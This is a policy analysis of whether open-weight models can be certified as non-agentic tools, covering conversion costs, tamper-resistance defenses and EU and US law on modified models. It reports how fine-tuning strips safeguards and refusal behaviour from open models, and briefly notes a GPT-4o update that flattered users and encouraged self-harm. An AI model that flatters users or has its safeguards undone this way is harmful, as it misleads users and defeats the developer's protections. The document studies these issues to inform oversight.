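The same $100,000 can produce very different agents depending on what the modifier already has, above all whether they have a good teacher model. An evaluator therefore has to specify which teachers, adapters, trajectories and environments the modifier can use, as well as how much money they can spend.

A realistic test of a model released today assumes that the modifier can use everything public, including strong open-weight agents, which AI companies themselves use as teachers. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Whether to include commercial models is less clear, because their owners may forbid using them as teachers and can cut off customers. But leaving them out would be optimistic, since several projects described earlier trained on trajectories from Claude or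 GPT models.

To estimate what would happen if developers had released only tools, an authority could also run the test a second time without a teacher that can act as an agent. The difference between the two results would show how much the certificate depends on other companies' releases, which the developer does not control.

These assumptions can become outdated during the test. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through and changed the comparison. Three months after gpt-oss, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the affected tests after a material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. A tool certificate would also need to require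 retesting after changes the developer doesn't make, such as the release of a better public teacher model or a new collection of training environments.

### Why failure proves little

If the evaluator makes an agent that crosses the threshold, the model shouldn't get the certificate. If every attempt fails, that is much weaker evidence that the model can't be made into such an agent. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

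If five independent teams each spend the full budget and all fail, the success rate per team could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, by the formula used for the trial with novices. Even if 59 teams all failed, the rate could be as high as 5%, which is enough that at least one team would probably succeed if many outside teams tried.

The real uncertainty is larger because evaluators aren't a random sample of the people who might fine-tune the model. Teams at one institute tend to share software and habits, so they may all miss the same trick. Casper and colleagues explain that even a single fine-tuning method has too many possible settings and datasets to test, and that nobody yet knows which can safely be skipped. In *Tmax*, for example, the 9-billion-parameter model's gain doubled between the paper's two versions, so an evaluator who stopped at the first result would have underestimated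 the model.

Tests of safeguards have the same problem. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) warns that such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

More attempts by different people would help. Casper and colleagues discuss a possible stage before full release in which customers use a fine-tuning service to train the model without receiving its weights. An authority could use such a service to run a public contest, with a prize for anyone who turns the model into an agent within the budget. That would attract methods the evaluator hadn't thought of, while the developer could still cancel the release. But some skilled teams might hold back their best methods until the weights were public, so a contest without a winner would also be weak evidence that it can't be done.

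### When the certificate expires

Even an accurate test result applies only to the prices and methods at the time of the test. For example, a hypothetical model might cost $200,000 to convert into an agent at release, and that price might then fall by two-thirds each year.

| Years after release | Cost of conversion |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $66,700 |
| 2 | $22,200 |
| 3 | $7,400 |
| 4 | $2,500 |

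If C₀ is the cost at release and r is the factor by which it falls each year, a certificate for a budget of B remains correct for:

T = ln(C₀/B) / ln r

If prices fall threefold a year, the certificate in this example would fail after about 15 months with a budget of $50,000, and after about two years and nine months with a budget of $10,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, it would last only 16 months with the $10,000 budget. Threefold may be too slow an assumption, since the cost of reaching about 40% on SWE-bench Verified fell roughly fourteenfold between DeepSWE-Preview and SERA, although much of that drop came from switching to imitation.

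A certificate could have an expiry date, after which the developer has to have the model tested again. This works for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can replace it. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. When a certificate for an open-weight model expires, the authority no longer vouches for the model, but people who have downloaded it can keep using it.

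An authority could instead build in a margin by testing with a larger budget than the one it cares about. To cover a budget of B for T years, the evaluator would have to spend B × rᵀ today, where r is the factor by which prices fall each year. If prices fall threefold a year, covering a $10,000 budget for three years would take a $270,000 test, and covering it for five years would take $2.4 million, which is in the same range as the budget OpenAI assumed. But no amount spent today buys trajectories from a teacher model that doesn't exist yet, and a single new release could suddenly cut the price of conversion.

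How long the margin has to last depends on what else people can download. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months. If open agents keep following the frontier that closely, a converted tool may soon be worse than agents anyone can download without further training, and a margin of a year or two might be enough. If regulators kept strong agents off the market, a convertible tool would stay valuable for much longer, and the margin would have to be larger.

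## Attempts to make open models resist agent training

How hard it is to turn a model into an agent depends partly on the model itself, so a developer might be able to make it harder before releasing the weights. The developer would aim for tamper resistance, which is how much further training a model withstands before a removed or blocked ability appears. Researchers have studied it mostly as a way to stop open models from helping with weapons or crime. Casper and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. For a tool certificate, "onerous" would mean that agent training takes more than the budget the certificate covers.

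### Training that anticipates later training

One method is to rehearse the attack. The developer's software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for k steps on the task it is meant to block, and measures how well the copy has learned that task. It then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would have worked less well, and repeats the cycle. A simple version of the objective is to minimize:

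L_keep(w) − λ·L_block(w + Δₖ)

Here w is the model's weights, and Δₖ is the change that k steps of fine-tuning would make to them. L_keep is the model's error on ordinary work, L_block is its error on the blocked task after the fine-tuning, and λ sets how much the blocking matters. Because of the minus sign, training favors weights from which the blocked task is hard to learn.

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues trained a small language model to sort biographies by profession while making it hard to retrain for identifying the subject's gender, and largely succeeded. *SOPHON* (2024) applied the idea to image models and reported that retraining a protected model for a blocked task could take as much effort as training one from scratch. TAR (2024), short for tampering attack resistance, extended the approach to chat models with billions of parameters.

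Casper and colleagues observe that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but that the best result in outside researchers' tests is resistance to several hundred steps. Several defenses that had worked in their developers' tests later failed when other people changed the training settings. One likely reason is that each method trains the model against only a narrow class of attacks. In the formula above, for example, nothing directly penalizes learning after step k.

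The broadest recent test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 open models, five of them with built-in defenses. It scored each model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. Attacks could push every model above 0.74 while preserving at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. TAR lowered the highest compliance score for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model answered only about 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Wrongly formatted answers account for 8 points of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest.

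Defenses did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 training steps. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster, and after this attack Qwen3-8B's compliance score was 0.07 with the defense and 0.56 without it. No defense they tested withstood a full-strength attack.

These experiments measured models' tendency to refuse requests more than their ability to carry them out. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to do so, whereas a tool-like model lacks the ability to finish a 50-turn task. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about agency.

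### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove something that a model has already learned. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, compares the model's internal activity h with its original activity h₀. In simplified form, training minimizes:

‖h(keep) − h₀(keep)‖² + λ·max(0, cos(h(forget), h₀(forget)))

The first term preserves the model's activity on ordinary text. The second contains the cosine between the model's current and original activity on unwanted text, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pushing the cosine toward 0 disrupts how the model originally processed that text.

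In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking had little effect on ordinary ability but wore off quickly under further training, even on encyclopedia articles. That is a bad sign for attempts to block agent training, because someone could remove the block by accident. According to Casper and colleagues, further training has consistently undone even the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

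*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) studies unlearning in agents, but with nearly the opposite aim. A model that has forgotten a fact can often look it up with a tool, so the researchers train the model not to do this. The training reduces leakage of forgotten facts but doesn't always eliminate it. It also preserves the model's general ability to use tools, which is part of what a certifier would want to remove.

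### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

It seems harder to teach a model something it never learned than to restore something a developer has suppressed. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

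The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. The filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

These models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers neither trained them to follow instructions nor tested them as agents. The tests used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could answer such questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the models were trained further. To go beyond filtering, the researchers mixed false information about biological threats into the training data, but this often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them.

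Other evidence on filtering is mixed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. On a test of harmful abilities, this cut the models' advantage over random guessing by a third, and it preserved their useful abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that developers can filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, at low cost and even with imperfect labels. But Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss.

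Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but that it hasn't worked for some niche topics or for propensities such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant and can learn to be either from many kinds of text.

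*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, found that 6.9-billion-parameter models behaved better when their training data included more text about well-behaved AI, and that the effect lasted through later training. Pretraining can therefore shape a propensity, but this improvement came from adding text rather than removing it.

### What the same resistance would be worth against agent training

O'Brien and colleagues ran the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in about 17 hours on two processors, which would probably cost less than $200 to rent. They argue that good data is the larger obstacle, because the biology documents and test questions came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

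Someone training an agent doesn't face that obstacle, because hundreds of thousands of trajectories are already public. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on biology for 300 million tokens, which was as far as the tests went. That many tokens is about 9,400 agent trajectories of 32,000 tokens each. Shen and colleagues paid $0.056 per trajectory for training alone, so if a developer could make a model equally resistant to agent training, getting through 300 million tokens would cost about $530. The resistance might last longer, but the only level demonstrated would add little to the price of an agent.

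### Why agency is harder to separate

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Agency is an extreme case of this problem. At each turn of a software repair, the model reads some text and writes a sensible next step, which is also what people want from a tool. If a developer tried to block agent training with the first formula above, L_keep and L_block would cover much the same work.

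Long tasks make the conflict sharper. For a model to complete fewer than 10% of 80-turn tasks, its chance of an unrecoverable mistake has to be above 2.8% per turn. At 1%, it would complete 45% of them. A developer who wanted to keep the certificate would therefore have to stop the tool from becoming 99% reliable at individual steps, even though its users would want that reliability. Real models can sometimes recover from mistakes, so a developer could try to suppress that skill instead, but people also want a tool that detects its own errors.

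Training results also suggest that the abilities overlap. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone produced worse agents than mixing in general instructions, and concludes that agent skill depends on broad abilities. *LIMI* (2025) reports better results from about 78 examples than other models achieved with 10,000. That few examples can't teach much programming or planning, so the starting model probably already had most of the skills it needed.

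Some parts of agency, such as the format of tool calls and the habit of continuing until a task is done, may be easier to separate because models rarely learn them from ordinary text. Unfortunately for certifiers, these parts also seem to be among the easiest to add back.

### Short-sighted models, oracles and predictors

In a footnote, Aguirre suggests "myopic" models with weakened planning, but gives no design. If this means training a model without rewarding it for the later consequences of its answers, the model may be less likely to develop goals of its own. It could still write a good plan on request, and a harness could carry it out.

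A model that actually plans badly would be a better candidate for a certificate, but it would be less useful for proofs, research projects or program design. The planning can also come from outside the model. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, people had laid out the stages of a software repair in the harness, so the model didn't have to. A stronger open model could also write the plan and leave the weak planner to carry out the steps.

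Aguirre also suggests an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. Avoiding them is a kind of refusal, and Hossain and colleagues weakened refusals in all 21 models they tested.

A pure predictor such as Scientist AI has no refusal behavior to remove, but a harness can still turn it into an agent, and the guarantees that Bengio and colleagues offer don't cover that use. Further training can also turn an ordinary base model into an agent, as Kuaishou's work on Qwen3-8B showed.

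### Leaving out agent trajectories

Developers could instead remove records of agents at work from the pretraining data. At the moment they are moving toward adding more. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a plan to create hundreds of billions of tokens of agent data for pretraining.

Removing agent data would probably make conversion somewhat harder, since models exposed to tool use early in *MidTool* kept an advantage after later training. But Llama 2 had seen almost no agent data, and outsiders still turned it into a weak agent within three months. It's also unclear what a filter should remove. Forum threads about broken computers, laboratory notes and repair diaries all describe people trying something, seeing the result and trying again, and a model might also learn to plan from recipes and detective stories.

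No one appears to have published an experiment that tried to block agent training and measured how well the block worked. The closest evidence comes from two models built for other reasons. The first, described on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text written before 1931, so its pretraining included no computer code or agent trajectories. The second has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computing, but on modern text. According to *Introducing talkie*, models trained on the old text can write some correct Python programs after seeing a few examples, though far fewer than models trained on web data.

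ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, describes training the older-text model to imitate 100,000 software repair trajectories. The control model in ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder* went through the same training. *mini-coder* provides a third comparison, with a modern 4-billion-parameter model and four times as many trajectories. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, with the two talkie models tested on a working subset of 446 tasks.

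| Starting model | Pretraining text | Trajectories | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, 13 billion parameters | English from before 1931 | 100,000 | not reported | 4.5 |
| talkie-web, 13 billion parameters | Modern web text | 100,000 | not reported | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | Its developer's own mix | 400,000 | 4.0 | 26.8 |

The old-text model solved an average of 20 tasks over five runs, and the control solved about 26 over three, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out everything about computers is a far stricter filter than any developer of a useful tool would accept, yet it did not stop the model from learning to act in a harness and repair some software.

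Filtering could still be useful despite this result. Both models would pass as tools under a 10% threshold, and the difference between two stronger models might have been larger. Qwen3-4B did much better despite being less than a third of the size, probably because of its better pretraining and the extra trajectories. A model that knows very little is hard to turn into a good agent, but it is also not very useful as a tool.

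### An experiment on agency itself

A first experiment could use Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because several teams have already measured what agent training does to it. A developer would apply a defense to one copy and leave another unchanged as the control. The defense would succeed only if the defended copy scored within, say, two points of the control on programming, planning and instruction-following tests that need only a single answer.

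A separate team would then spend up to $20,000 trying to turn each copy into an agent. The team would use the same trajectories and harnesses for both copies but could choose different training settings for each. One pass through 60,000 published trajectories costs about $3,400, so the budget would cover several attempts. The team would test the results on hidden tasks, including some outside software development.

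The main result would be the ratio of the two conversion costs:

R = cost to reach the threshold with the defense / cost without it

At $0.056 per trajectory, training the control on 491 trajectories, as many as Pan and colleagues used, would cost about $27 and might be enough to cross a 10% threshold. If the defended copy needed 5,016, as many as Yang and colleagues used, it would cost about $281, and R, the ratio of the two costs, would be about 10. If prices fell to a third each year, converting the defended copy would cost as little as converting the control does now in about two years. Because even the defended copy would cost less than $300 to convert today, the experiment should report the cost in dollars as well as the ratio.

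Testing a data filter would be more expensive because it requires new models. Three would be enough for a basic comparison:

| Model | Pretraining data |
|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary text and code, including agent trajectories |
| Filtered | The same data without agent trajectories or similar records |
| Random removal | The same data with an equal amount of random text removed |

The third model would show whether any difference came from the filter or from less varied data. All three would train on the same total number of tokens, then learn to follow instructions from data with no agent examples. The conversion team would again have $20,000 to spend on each model.

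The control needs to be capable of becoming a good agent. Otherwise the experiment would end like the talkie comparison, with models too weak to tell apart. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens might be enough. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, it would take:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

That is about 12 times the computing used for each talkie model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one H100 would need about 167,000 hours, which would cost roughly $350,000 at $2.08 an hour. The three models together would cost just over $1 million, not including any attempt to turn them into agents.

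## How the law treats a model modified after release

If developers can't make open models resist agent training, lawmakers can still decide who is responsible for the resulting agents. It could be the developer who released the weights, the person who trained them further, or whoever deploys the agent. The European Union and California have written rules on modified models that rely mainly on how much computing the training used.

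### What the EU asks of model providers

The EU's AI Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Whoever puts the model on the EU market is its provider and must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has a free and open-source license, usually only the last two duties apply.

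Providers of models with "systemic risk", including openly licensed ones, must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, order a recall and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

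### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, so the Commission supplied a test in its guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the amount of computing as an indication of such a change, with a threshold of a third of what the original training took. It expected few modifications to reach that threshold at first. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, but if the original model has systemic risk, they include the heavier duties for such models.

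Turning a tool into an agent looks like a significant change in capabilities, however little compute it takes. The guidelines leave some room to argue that whoever makes such a change becomes a provider, because they aren't binding and the one-third compute threshold is only "indicative". But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass that threshold. Someone who trains an agent with less compute can therefore expect the Commission not to treat them as a provider.

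The Commission doesn't appear to have changed this rule in 2026. That year's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10²³ as the threshold for a general-purpose model. The rule could change, because the Commission's priorities for the year include a review of the computing thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

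### How far agent training falls below the threshold

Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. The guidelines' formula allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (32.8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. The DeepSWE-Preview run, which turned this model into a better agent, took 9,216 hours on H100 processors. In its own examples the Commission gives the H100 a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the run used 40% of that, which is probably too high for reinforcement learning, the total is:

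9,216 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations

The run used just over half a percent of the threshold. The team could have repeated it about 180 times, at a cost of roughly $3.5 million, before becoming a provider. The official count would probably be lower, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights, and much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts.

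Training a model to imitate another uses far less compute than the threshold. One pass through the 25,224 trajectories used to train the best SERA model, at 32,000 tokens each, takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or one fifteen-thousandth of the threshold. The trainer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher model, though Aguirre's accounting rules would include it.

Lowering the fraction wouldn't solve the problem. The Commission would have to cut it from one third to less than 0.2% to cover DeepSWE-Preview, and to about 0.002% to cover the SERA run. At that level the rule would also cover a company that trained a model on the same amount of customer-service transcripts, because an operation count doesn't measure what the model learned. It could still fail to cover someone who merged in another person's agent training, because merging takes almost no computing.

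If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing went into training the original model, the threshold for a model without systemic risk drops to a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². Three training runs the size of DeepSWE-Preview's would together exceed that. If Alibaba had revealed too little for anyone to estimate this figure for Qwen3-32B, people modifying the model would have faced a threshold about 70 times lower.

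Cursor's Composer 2 probably crossed the one-third threshold. If the figure from Cursor's vice president is right, the company used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot, or about nine times the threshold.

### Who answers for the agent in Europe

Under the Act's rules for models, it seems that nobody has to assess DeepSWE-Preview as an agent. Qwen3-32B was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk, and Alibaba has no duty to assess what the model might do or what others might build from it. Because the license is open, Alibaba must provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It has until August 2027 to do so because it released the model before the rules applied. The team that trained the agent has no duties under these rules. Even if its training had crossed the threshold for modifiers, an open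 release would have left the team with only a copyright policy and a summary of its new data to provide, neither of which concerns the model's ability to act as an agent.

Foreseeable modification matters more when the original model has systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the risk. That suggests the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should include them in its assessment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how, under the voluntary Code of Practice, providers of these models are expected to test them with tools and inside harnesses, and to leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability. This comes close to testing what a model could become, but it covers only the largest models.

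The Act also regulates AI systems, and most agents count as systems, but most duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain products and systems for use in one of eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that repairs software would normally fall outside these categories. Mayer Brown notes that the rules for the eight areas don't apply until December 2027.

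Under the rules for systems, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, regardless of how much computation the change took. A $75 fine-tuning run could therefore make someone a provider if the resulting agent screened job applicants, but not if it wrote code. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, since the 2026 amendment, the original provider has to help the new one by sharing documentation and known weaknesses and by giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

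Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. A tool certificate depends on the same assumptions. They also argue that a model's provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. This is a problem for any official certifying the weights alone.

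### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have made the original developer responsible for much of what others did with its model. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause "critical harm". This included at least $500 million in damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

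Developers would have had to explain how they tested for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, giving the model tools and combining it with other software. The term therefore covered both agent training and a simple harness. Developers would also have had to review their safety plans every year and be able to shut down their models, but only the copies and derivatives they controlled.

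Responsibility passed to the modifier only if fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That many operations would cost about $44 million at $2.08 per GPU-hour, under the assumptions used above for DeepSWE-Preview. Fine-tuning DeepSWE-Preview took less than a two-thousandth as many operations.

However, the bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap conversions that people actually carry out. The gap may have been a drafting error, because the testing duties covered fine-tuning regardless of cost, but a developer's lawyers would surely have raised it.

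Senate Bill 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires much less. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Under a literal reading, someone who adds a few dollars' worth of training to a model already above the threshold has also trained a "frontier model", though enforcement on that basis seems unlikely. The original developer has to plan for catastrophic risks and report on them, but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law doesn't make the developer liable for what happens downstream.

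| Law | When a modifier takes on a provider's or developer's duties | Does foreseeable modification count against the original developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above a third of the original computing | Partly, for models with systemic risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | Yes, for models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
| SB 53 | When the combined total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, though the reach of this is unclear | Not through liability |

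Training Qwen3-32B took about 7% of the computing needed for either California bill to apply, so neither would have covered the model or the agent made from it.

### The federal proposals

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

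The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could then find out how easily someone could turn the model into an agent, though that finding, like any certificate, could go out of date.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Suppose a company releases a tool, somebody else trains it into an agent, and the agent damages a third party's computer system. A court would have to decide whether the agent was still the company's model, and whose intentions determine whether the damage was unintended.

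### Alternatives to counting operations

A law could apply to any modified model that passes a test of ability, such as completing tasks of a certain length, however little computing its training used. The Commission says in its guidelines that it may in future use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. It can already designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of the computing used to train it. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how readily it learns new tasks. In principle, the Commission could designate a tool because it was easy to train into an agent. But according to LexisNexis, the Commission has made the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority for 2026.

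The main objection to testing modified models is that somebody has to do it. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Hugging Face receives around 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, more than five for each member of that unit, and Qwen is only one family of models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a US proposal because its testing requirement would have force only if the government's testing center could keep pace with new releases. If modifiers test their own models instead, they learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they can estimate the computing in advance. Testing the original model under an assumed fine-tuning budget would require far fewer tests, but a model that passed might still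 be turned into an agent.

Lawmakers could instead put the duties on whoever deploys an agent, regardless of where the model came from. The deployer knows what the agent is for and can limit its access or switch it off. The EU already has a modest rule of this kind for those who build agents. Mayer Brown reports that, under new transparency guidelines, an agent dealing with people must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Such duties would work reasonably well for banks, hospitals and software companies. They would do little about a fraudster running an agent on a private computer, and they could burden small businesses that lack the expertise to judge a model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that US software vendors have sometimes made users responsible for managing risks over which they had little practical control. Duties on deployers would also make a tool certificate less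 important, because the law would apply to the agent in use whatever an official had found about the weights.

The third option is to hold the original developer liable for conversions it should have foreseen, as SB 1047 tried to do for the largest models and as Aguirre's proposal might for many more. This would give developers a reason to test how easily their models become agents. But almost any conversion of a capable model is foreseeable when it takes only a few thousand dollars and published trajectories, so for strong models the rule might amount to a penalty for releasing them at all. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the US proposal also lacks a workable standard of liability for severe harms.
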